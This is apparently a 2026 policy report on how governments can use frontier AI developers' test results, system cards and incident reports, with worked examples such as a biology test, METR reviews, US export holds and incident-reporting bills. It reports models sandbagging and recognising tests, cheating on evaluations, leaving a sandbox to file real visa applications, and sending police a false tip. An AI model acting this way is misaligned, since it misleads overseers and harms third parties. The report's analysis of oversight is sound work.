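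In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October statement, unless the situation changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. Publishing the same measures monthly, with fixed definitions, would help officials tell which explanation is right.

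## Capability and risk results, produced by developers' own tests

A developer can look up what share of its code AI wrote in its records, but it has to run tests to find out whether a model could help someone design a new biological weapon. The developer chooses the test, runs it and decides what the score means, and its choices can change the answer.

### One biology test, step by step

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one biology test in enough detail for readers to follow it from the threat to the conclusion.

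Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new one. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic wrote this threshold itself, and its August 2026 risk report lists a recent update to it. A model could cross the threshold more easily if it only had to save those specialists several months of work.

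Anthropic then chose a harmless task that calls for some of the same skills. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has used it since 2018 to assess specialists in biology and machine learning. The model gets RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The choice of task matters because this task rewards data analysis, at which the model is strong. A team developing a weapon would also have to plan laboratory work, and Anthropic's reviewers found the model weaker at that.

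Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with a graphics processor, a million tokens and two hours to run its software tools, while people had two to three hours for the whole task. A million tokens cost about $50 at the model's public price, far less than a specialist earns in that time, so a determined user could afford many more. Anthropic also ran a more generous version, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. Anthropic made all three changes at once, so it's unclear which helped, but the standard version evidently understated what the model can do.

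Dyno graded the results. The score for predictions is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of sequences and $d_i$ is the difference between a sequence's true rank and its predicted rank, assuming no ties. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about 0. The score for designs is the true score of the best sequence the model proposed.

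A model can get a high ρ by ranking the poor sequences correctly, although someone designing a molecule cares about the best ones. Anthropic therefore now also reports the correlation for the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the designs. The company says these measures separate recent models better, but which model appears stronger sometimes depends on the measure. In the generous version, Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the top 5%, although its best designs in the standard version were typically better.

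Anthropic compared the model's scores with those of the 57 people Dyno had tested. The model passes the first benchmark if its mean score beats the 75th percentile, or about 43 of the 57, and the second if its mean beats the best person's score. The second benchmark would probably be higher if Dyno had tested 500 people, and lower if it had tested ordinary graduate students. Anyone who took the test in 2018 also had to use older software.

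Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark for both predictions and designs. One of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction, so it would have passed the second benchmark on that measure if Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the mean. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labor market on such tasks.

### From a score to a decision

Even so, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross CB-2. It describes the RNA test as necessary but insufficient: a low score could have shown that the model was below the threshold, but no score could have shown on its own that the model had crossed it. The decision depended mostly on what people thought of the model after working with it.

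Specialists in biological and chemical defense developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable expert), and a third gave it 0. The median of those three ratings is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average matters with so few raters. No expert gave a 4. Reviewers complained that the model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm figures.

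Another exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so another company could reasonably have given this result more weight than Anthropic did.

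Experts generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the finished model's, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

Anthropic still had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. It treated the model as having crossed CB-1, though it couldn't be certain. The model had scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. With a threshold of 0.85, only the second score would have been notable. Anthropic kept the protections that go with CB-1, such as filters on dangerous requests, and judged the remaining risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". It also restricted access to some advanced biology, as if the model might be close to CB-2.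 These precautions are sensible, but "low" doesn't refer to an agreed level of risk, and another company could use the word for a much larger one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, didn't cross CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Graders in that model's exercise estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An official reading these figures can't tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the decision.

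### Tests that measure something else

A score can be accurate and still not measure the intended ability. Anthropic worries that this is true of its test of whether a model can design DNA that would get past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. The grading software may reject some designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but with grading this uncertain, that result is neither very alarming nor very reassuring. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

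Small changes to a test can also reorder the models. Anthropic recently updated a virology exam to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but someone who saw only one version could easily have concluded that one model knew more virology.

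A score based on single attempts also doesn't measure how reliable a model is over many attempts. A model that was right 97% of the time would get ten answers in a row right only 74% of the time if its errors were independent.

The risk determines whether the higher or the lower figure matters. An attacker who can recognize a good answer can keep trying until the model produces one. A hospital needs the model to be right every time, so a single-try score would overstate the model's reliability for that use.

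An answer key can also be wrong, so a test may count a correct answer as a mistake and understate the model's ability. A specialist can recheck a calculation, but a plan for a biology experiment is much harder to recheck without running it, and graders may mark down a good idea because it is unfamiliar.

Comparisons between AI and people depend partly on which people were tested and how. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, leaves out a human pass rate because that rate would vary with people's experience, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work first. Dyno had to make similar choices for its RNA test, and those choices carry over to Anthropic's benchmarks.

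Developers also treat their employees' opinions as evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

### Models that recognize tests or cheat on them

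The discussion so far assumes that models follow the rules and do their best in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, states that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can recognize a test and behave differently in it. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) reports that some have deliberately scored lower when told that a high score might bring restrictions.

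Deliberate underperformance undermines reassuring results in particular, because a model that holds back can get the same score as one that lacks the ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR based this conclusion partly on an AI review of the model's written reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so it relied to some extent on the company's word. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

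Cheating usually pushes scores up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests without being prompted to. The rate of attempts over 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI counted the attempts with an automated monitor that may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

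AISI's staff read the records of test runs to keep successful cheating out of the published scores, and as far as they know, none has been included. They can't rely on asking the models, which described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI expects that its methods may work less well as models become more capable.

In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating undermined the measurement. METR (2026) normally counts an attempt to cheat as a failure, but it also calculated the result in other ways. The table combines METR's figures with one from R&D World.

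| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same model and tasks, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It deserves credit for publishing all three, since a developer that preferred a low or a high number could have reported only that one.

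### Weak elicitation and outgrown tests

Testers can also miss an ability because they use the model badly. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for well-practiced researchers. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, the teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, which the model itself didn't necessarily cause. If the trouble slowed them down, the exercise understated what the model could do with better tools.

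CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, shows a similar effect. The model is given old code, logs and messages from the company and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower because it tended to stop investigating sooner.

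Other tests have become too easy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months and that models were rapidly passing expert baselines. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's time horizon suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

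Without those tests, Anthropic relies on more indirect evidence. Either of two conditions would meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company thinks a model that could do so would score at least 85% on CoBench. The second is that AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic judges by whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace. It bases this judgment partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00), and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). These intervals overlap so much that the index alone can hardly show which model is stronger, and it is even less able to show whether research has doubled in speed.

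The argument over that doubling shows how little the indirect evidence can settle. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

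METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 still reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold increase from a doubling, so an official would do better to ask for the estimate and its range than for a yes or no.

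### What a result can still establish

A result can be informative even if the test is imperfect, provided that someone has a rough idea of how often the test goes wrong. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has a certain ability. Let q be the chance that the test finds the ability if the model has it, and f the chance that the test seems to find it if the model doesn't. Then

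$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)f}$$

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose p is 50%, q is only 60% because elicitation is weak, and f is 5% because false alarms are rare. If the test finds the ability, the probability that the model has it rises to 92%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 30%, which is far too high to be reassuring if the ability is dangerous. If much better elicitation raised q to 95%, not finding the ability would lower the probability to 5%.

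Finding an ability is therefore strong evidence that the model has it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. This holds only while false alarms are rare. If undetected cheating raised f to 30% in the first example, finding the ability would raise the probability that the model has it only to 67%. Testers also have to consider what the developer trained the model to do. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on one AI research task that METR gave it, but METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 can do that task, but it may not be equally good at AI research in general.

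Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. This shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the simulation, even if it fails a later attempt, but not whether it could defeat an alert security team at a real company.

The number of attempts limits what a negative result can rule out. If a model succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability

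$$(1-s)^n$$

Anthropic used eight attempts in the RNA test. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all eight 43% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight failures rule out only success rates above about 31%. An attacker who could make 100 attempts might succeed with a model whose success rate was far lower. A developer can make a negative result more convincing by allowing more attempts and showing that scores stop rising as the model gets more time, more tokens and better tools.

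### Who ran the test, when and with what access

An official who can't judge a result can still use ordinary records to check who ran the test, when, and with what access. The records also show how many attempts and tokens the testers allowed, which helps the official decide how much weight to give a negative result.

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, half the minimum that Europe's Code of Practice recommends for a testing team. It ran three evaluations of its own, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called its assessment preliminary, and an official could have concluded the same from the dates and the list of evidence.

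The terms of METR's work vary a good deal. They appear in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR published with a note on its independence, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's project | What METR could use | The developer's power over publication |
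|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The model, and sensitive information under a nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| AI research acceleration at Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

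Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review, but the review drew on only one internal document. METR saw far more internal material for the acceleration assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. That is a fair concern about publication, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the same evidence from a government that can keep it confidential.

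### Government testing

Developers' conflict of interest is one reason governments run tests themselves. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It tests hacking ability with its own set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with longer simulated attacks. Its staff, who have no product to release, choose the tasks and the scoring rules. They can also run the same tests on models from competing companies. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models from the United States in hacking ability.

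The developer still controls much of what the testers can see, unless it has published the model's weights. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. AISI also warns that fast releases may leave outside testers too little time for the checks needed for a reliable result. A company can cause this problem just by providing the model late.

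Government testers face the same scientific problems as other testers. They can choose a poor substitute for a dangerous task or fail to get a model's best performance. CAISI's staff still regard how to measure AI's help with realistic laboratory work as an open question. Government testing mainly removes the developer's control over the choice of test and the scoring.

### Independent verifiers and reporting standards

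An independent verifier, of the kind the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers, can examine a company's argument as well as its scores. METR's reviews show that this can reveal disagreements an official would miss by reading only Anthropic's reports. In May, METR rejected the support Anthropic offered for a conclusion, and in November it accepted the company's view of the risk but doubted its view of the threshold.

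A verifier mostly works with what the developer has already done. It can point out that a survey was too small or that nobody tried a larger token budget, but it can't recover the missing results from the files. It needs the time and authority to ask for new tests, and the right to report its findings to the government without the developer's approval. Under voluntary agreements, the developer decides how much of this to allow.

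California's law lets companies design their own risk practices and relies on others to verify them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. That seems right, because a right to verify is of little use without enough people who know how to do it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard terms of access for outside testers, so that they don't have to negotiate with each developer. It also recommends that policymakers ensure people can still read models' reasoning, since testers depend on it to notice when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

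Reporting standards would help with a different problem, that readers often can't tell how a company produced a number. AISI says the international network of government testing bodies continued its work on best practice in Seoul in July 2026. A useful standard would require developers to report the model version, the number of attempts, the time and tokens allowed, the tools, the people used for comparison, how cheating was handled, and any changes since the last report. Anthropic already reports most of this for the RNA test, so readers can see where another choice would have mattered. If every developer reported these details, officials could at least tell when two scores weren't comparable.

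A standard of this kind would still let the company choose the threat, the threshold and the meaning of "low". Developers could narrow that freedom by filing a test plan with the government before testing begins. For instance, Anthropic could state that it would treat its next model as having crossed CB-2 if the model's mean RNA score beat the best person's and at least two outside experts rated its help a 4. The company might choose the numbers badly, and might have good reasons to depart from them once it saw the results. But the plan would be dated, and the company would have to explain any departure.

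## What governments have learned from reports so far

A test plan filed in advance helps only if someone in the government reads it and can act on it. Officials have only a short and uneven record of using what developers tell them. In 2026 the US government held back models from two companies because of what it believed the models could do, yet its only known compulsory survey of training plans is almost three years old.

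### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after President Biden's executive order. According to its notice in the Federal Register, the survey covered the subjects listed in the order, from planned training to red-team results. BIS could start collecting these facts without first settling how to test a model.

BIS sent the survey to companies it had "identified" as developing such models or planning to, so a laboratory quietly preparing its first large training run might not have received it. The rule BIS proposed that September would have closed this gap by making each company responsible for coming forward.

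BIS said whom it had surveyed, but not what they answered or whether anyone checked the answers. The notice does show that BIS treated the answers as a baseline, so a company that had answered fully would later have reported only additions and changes. Those updates never became compulsory because the rule never took effect. Companies have probably now finished or abandoned every training run they were planning in January 2024, so an official could compare the plans with what happened to learn how far to trust developers' forecasts of their own dates and compute.

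### One incident under two laws

California passed SB 53 partly to gather evidence. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to a dilemma, since regulating too early may lock in measures that don't work but waiting too long leaves people exposed. They call the law a critical first step, but California still has to make basic decisions, such as how detailed the companies' published frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The law had been in force for only ten months when they wrote, so it is early to expect the state to have done much with the information it receives.

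The quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public can't see whether any of them led California to act. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized information about incident reports every year, starting in 2027.

The best-known incident of 2026 may not appear in California's incident reports. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. Since the company and the facts were the same in both places, the difference is most likely due to how each law defines a reportable incident.

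The European notice gave officials OpenAI's account, but nobody else had to confirm it. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed the attack identified concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An obvious first step for an investigator would be to compare Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's.

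### What agencies could have known about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CAISI could already test the company's models before release. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and has since renegotiated them.

On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

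NIST did not name the models, so its total doesn't show whether CAISI had tested Mythos Preview before April. By early May the National Security Agency (NSA) had used the model to look for vulnerabilities in government software, according to a New York Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. This kind of evidence is unusually direct because an engineer can confirm any flaw the model finds in software the government runs, without having to judge whether a test resembles the real task.

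Some officials had expected such a problem. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the administration was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for government use. One source said this work had begun before Mythos came out. But an official who expects models to become more dangerous still doesn't know which company will finish one or when. NIST's description of the agreements includes joint research and tests before and after release, but no duty to tell the center about planned training runs.

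### Two companies' models held back

In June the administration went from testing models to restricting them. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also covered access by any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models.

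Less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

| | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required an export license | Asked for a limited release |
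| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Stage | Models already in use | Before release |
| Reason given | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Immediate effect | Anthropic disabled both models | About 20 approved customers |
| Next step | Commerce withdrew the order on June 30 | OpenAI planned to widen access in stages |

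Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the order in a letter to Anthropic. According to Reuters, which saw a copy, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The order lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). When Lutnick withdrew it, he cited a BIS evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion is when a product reaches people or uses the government wants to keep it from.

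The models' underlying abilities probably changed little in 18 days. Anthropic could more easily have changed who had access to them and which safeguards were in place, and officials can check much of that from account records and identity checks. The government seems to have started the hold because of what it believed about the models' capabilities, and facts about access may have helped to end it. It is hard to be more definite, because the public statements give little detail. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify what had improved. The government also had not published the June 12 order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

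OpenAI's case shows that a company's own risk threshold may carry little weight with a government. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that OpenAI said its new model, Sol, was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's threshold. The White House wanted a limited release anyway. The two positions are compatible, because the government may have set a lower threshold, and OpenAI itself cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a gradual release. But "Mythos-like" is a comparison with another model, and could mean a similar score on a particular hacking test or only a similar impression on the people who tried both.

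Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. CNN reported that AI companies were unsure at the time which agency was directing policy, which would leave them unable to tell whose test they had to pass.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law and questioned whether the government can dictate who may use an AI system. A congressional letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised similar questions within a week. Officials acted quickly without a new statute, but courts might not uphold the authority they relied on.

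### An unpublished threshold

An executive order from the same month set out a more regular procedure. Officials were to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. According to another firm, Pillsbury, the NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, which Commerce imposed on Anthropic under a different law.

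The White House finalized the testing framework in August. The framework is voluntary and covers models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

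The published order states the subject of the tests, the official who decides and the maximum period of access, but not the score at which a model becomes "covered".

Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that developers might game the benchmarks to escape regulation. A company that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them. This is a decent reason to keep the tasks secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold or the procedure, since these can be published without revealing the tasks, as schools publish the pass mark for an exam but not the questions.

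Without the tests' error rates, nobody outside the government can tell how many holds would be unnecessary. Suppose one new model in ten has dangerous hacking ability, and the tests flag 90% of those models but also 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, the tests would flag nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones, so half of the holds would be unnecessary. If the tests flagged only 1% of the harmless models, about one hold in eleven would be unnecessary.

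A hold also achieves less if foreign models are just as good. In June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models in cybersecurity. But the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models in hacking. These assessments may have covered different models at different times, but an official deciding whether to keep a model from foreign users needs to know which finding is right.

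### Reports of things that went wrong

Incident reports avoid most of these problems because they describe events. In early October, Anthropic told the government what several of its models had done during testing in previous months. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. In another incident, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

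Anthropic could establish these facts from its own logs, and the recipients had records too. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a State Department official gave the number of applications and said the department had processed none of them. Philadelphia's police said they had received the tip. Outside parties rarely have records like these that could confirm a capability result.

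Officials still disagreed about what to call the event. The State Department official said nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems, while the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Reports are hard to compare if each reader uses different words for the same thing.

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that defines some terms. As Hoefer explains, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, even if they affect nobody outside the company. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the guidance treats the attacker as the main cause. A near-miss is an event that created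 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The visa applications look like a control incident, since the model left a practice environment for a live one without anyone telling it to.

The task force had already made its own demand on October 9, when its leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement named no penalties or way to enforce it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting six days later. It did assign Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting system. The October 9 statement is therefore best read as a strong demand from powerful officials, but one with unclear legal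 force.

### Seven days from discovery

A bill in Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a clearer duty to report. It was introduced on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that something reportable has happened, or less if serious harm is imminent or under way. The Commerce Department would pass urgent reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours and other reports within 30 days. It could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

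The seven-day deadline runs from when the company finds out, but in Anthropic's cases most of the delay came before that. The model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If, for example, the exact dates were July 15, September 25 and October 5, the police waited 82 days, 72 of them before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A seven-day deadline would have brought the report forward by only three days. If the company had also reviewed its logs every week and recognized the problem, the police would have heard within 14 days.

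The bill sets no deadline for noticing an incident. The October guidance does more to help with detection because it asks for tamper-resistant logs. It also asks for root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation, but companies may ignore the guidance.

The bill would also require some reports that depend on measuring capabilities. Besides thefts of model weights and attempts to evade human control, a developer would have to report capabilities that could materially help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which developers the law covers, using "capability or other thresholds". If it chose capability thresholds, even a developer's duty to report a theft would depend on testing its model.

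The bill's near-miss provision is narrower than the guidance. It covers harms that were reasonably likely and were avoided only because of luck or someone outside the company. It doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event, although another provision might. Reports of what the safeguards caught would be useful because they would show officials which protections work.

Getting developers to be candid is also difficult because, as Hoefer observes, a good report describes what failed and what the engineers knew, which a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would also like to read. The bill would keep reports out of court and forbid governments from using the information in them to regulate or punish the developer. People could still sue using evidence they found independently, and agencies could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety.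 The reports' usefulness would depend heavily on how broadly agencies read that exception. If they read it narrowly, an official could learn from ten reports that the same safeguard kept failing but be unable to use them to make the developer fix it.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, other developers searched and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A rise in reports that autumn would therefore have been poor evidence that models were behaving worse. Matias and Zhang also warn that a reporting system for frontier developers misses publicly available models that anyone can run. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power malicious software that adapts as it spreads. If someone else misused one of these models, its developer might have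 no logs of the misuse and therefore nothing to report.

### Staff, storage and authority

In the United States, much of the work of reading developers' reports would fall to CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. If the center completed its 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. At that pace, spending the whole budget on evaluations would allow roughly $420,000 for each and leave nothing for reading developers' reports.

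The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute inconvenient findings, while others think the arrangement might bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true, and outsiders will struggle to judge while the findings stay unpublished.

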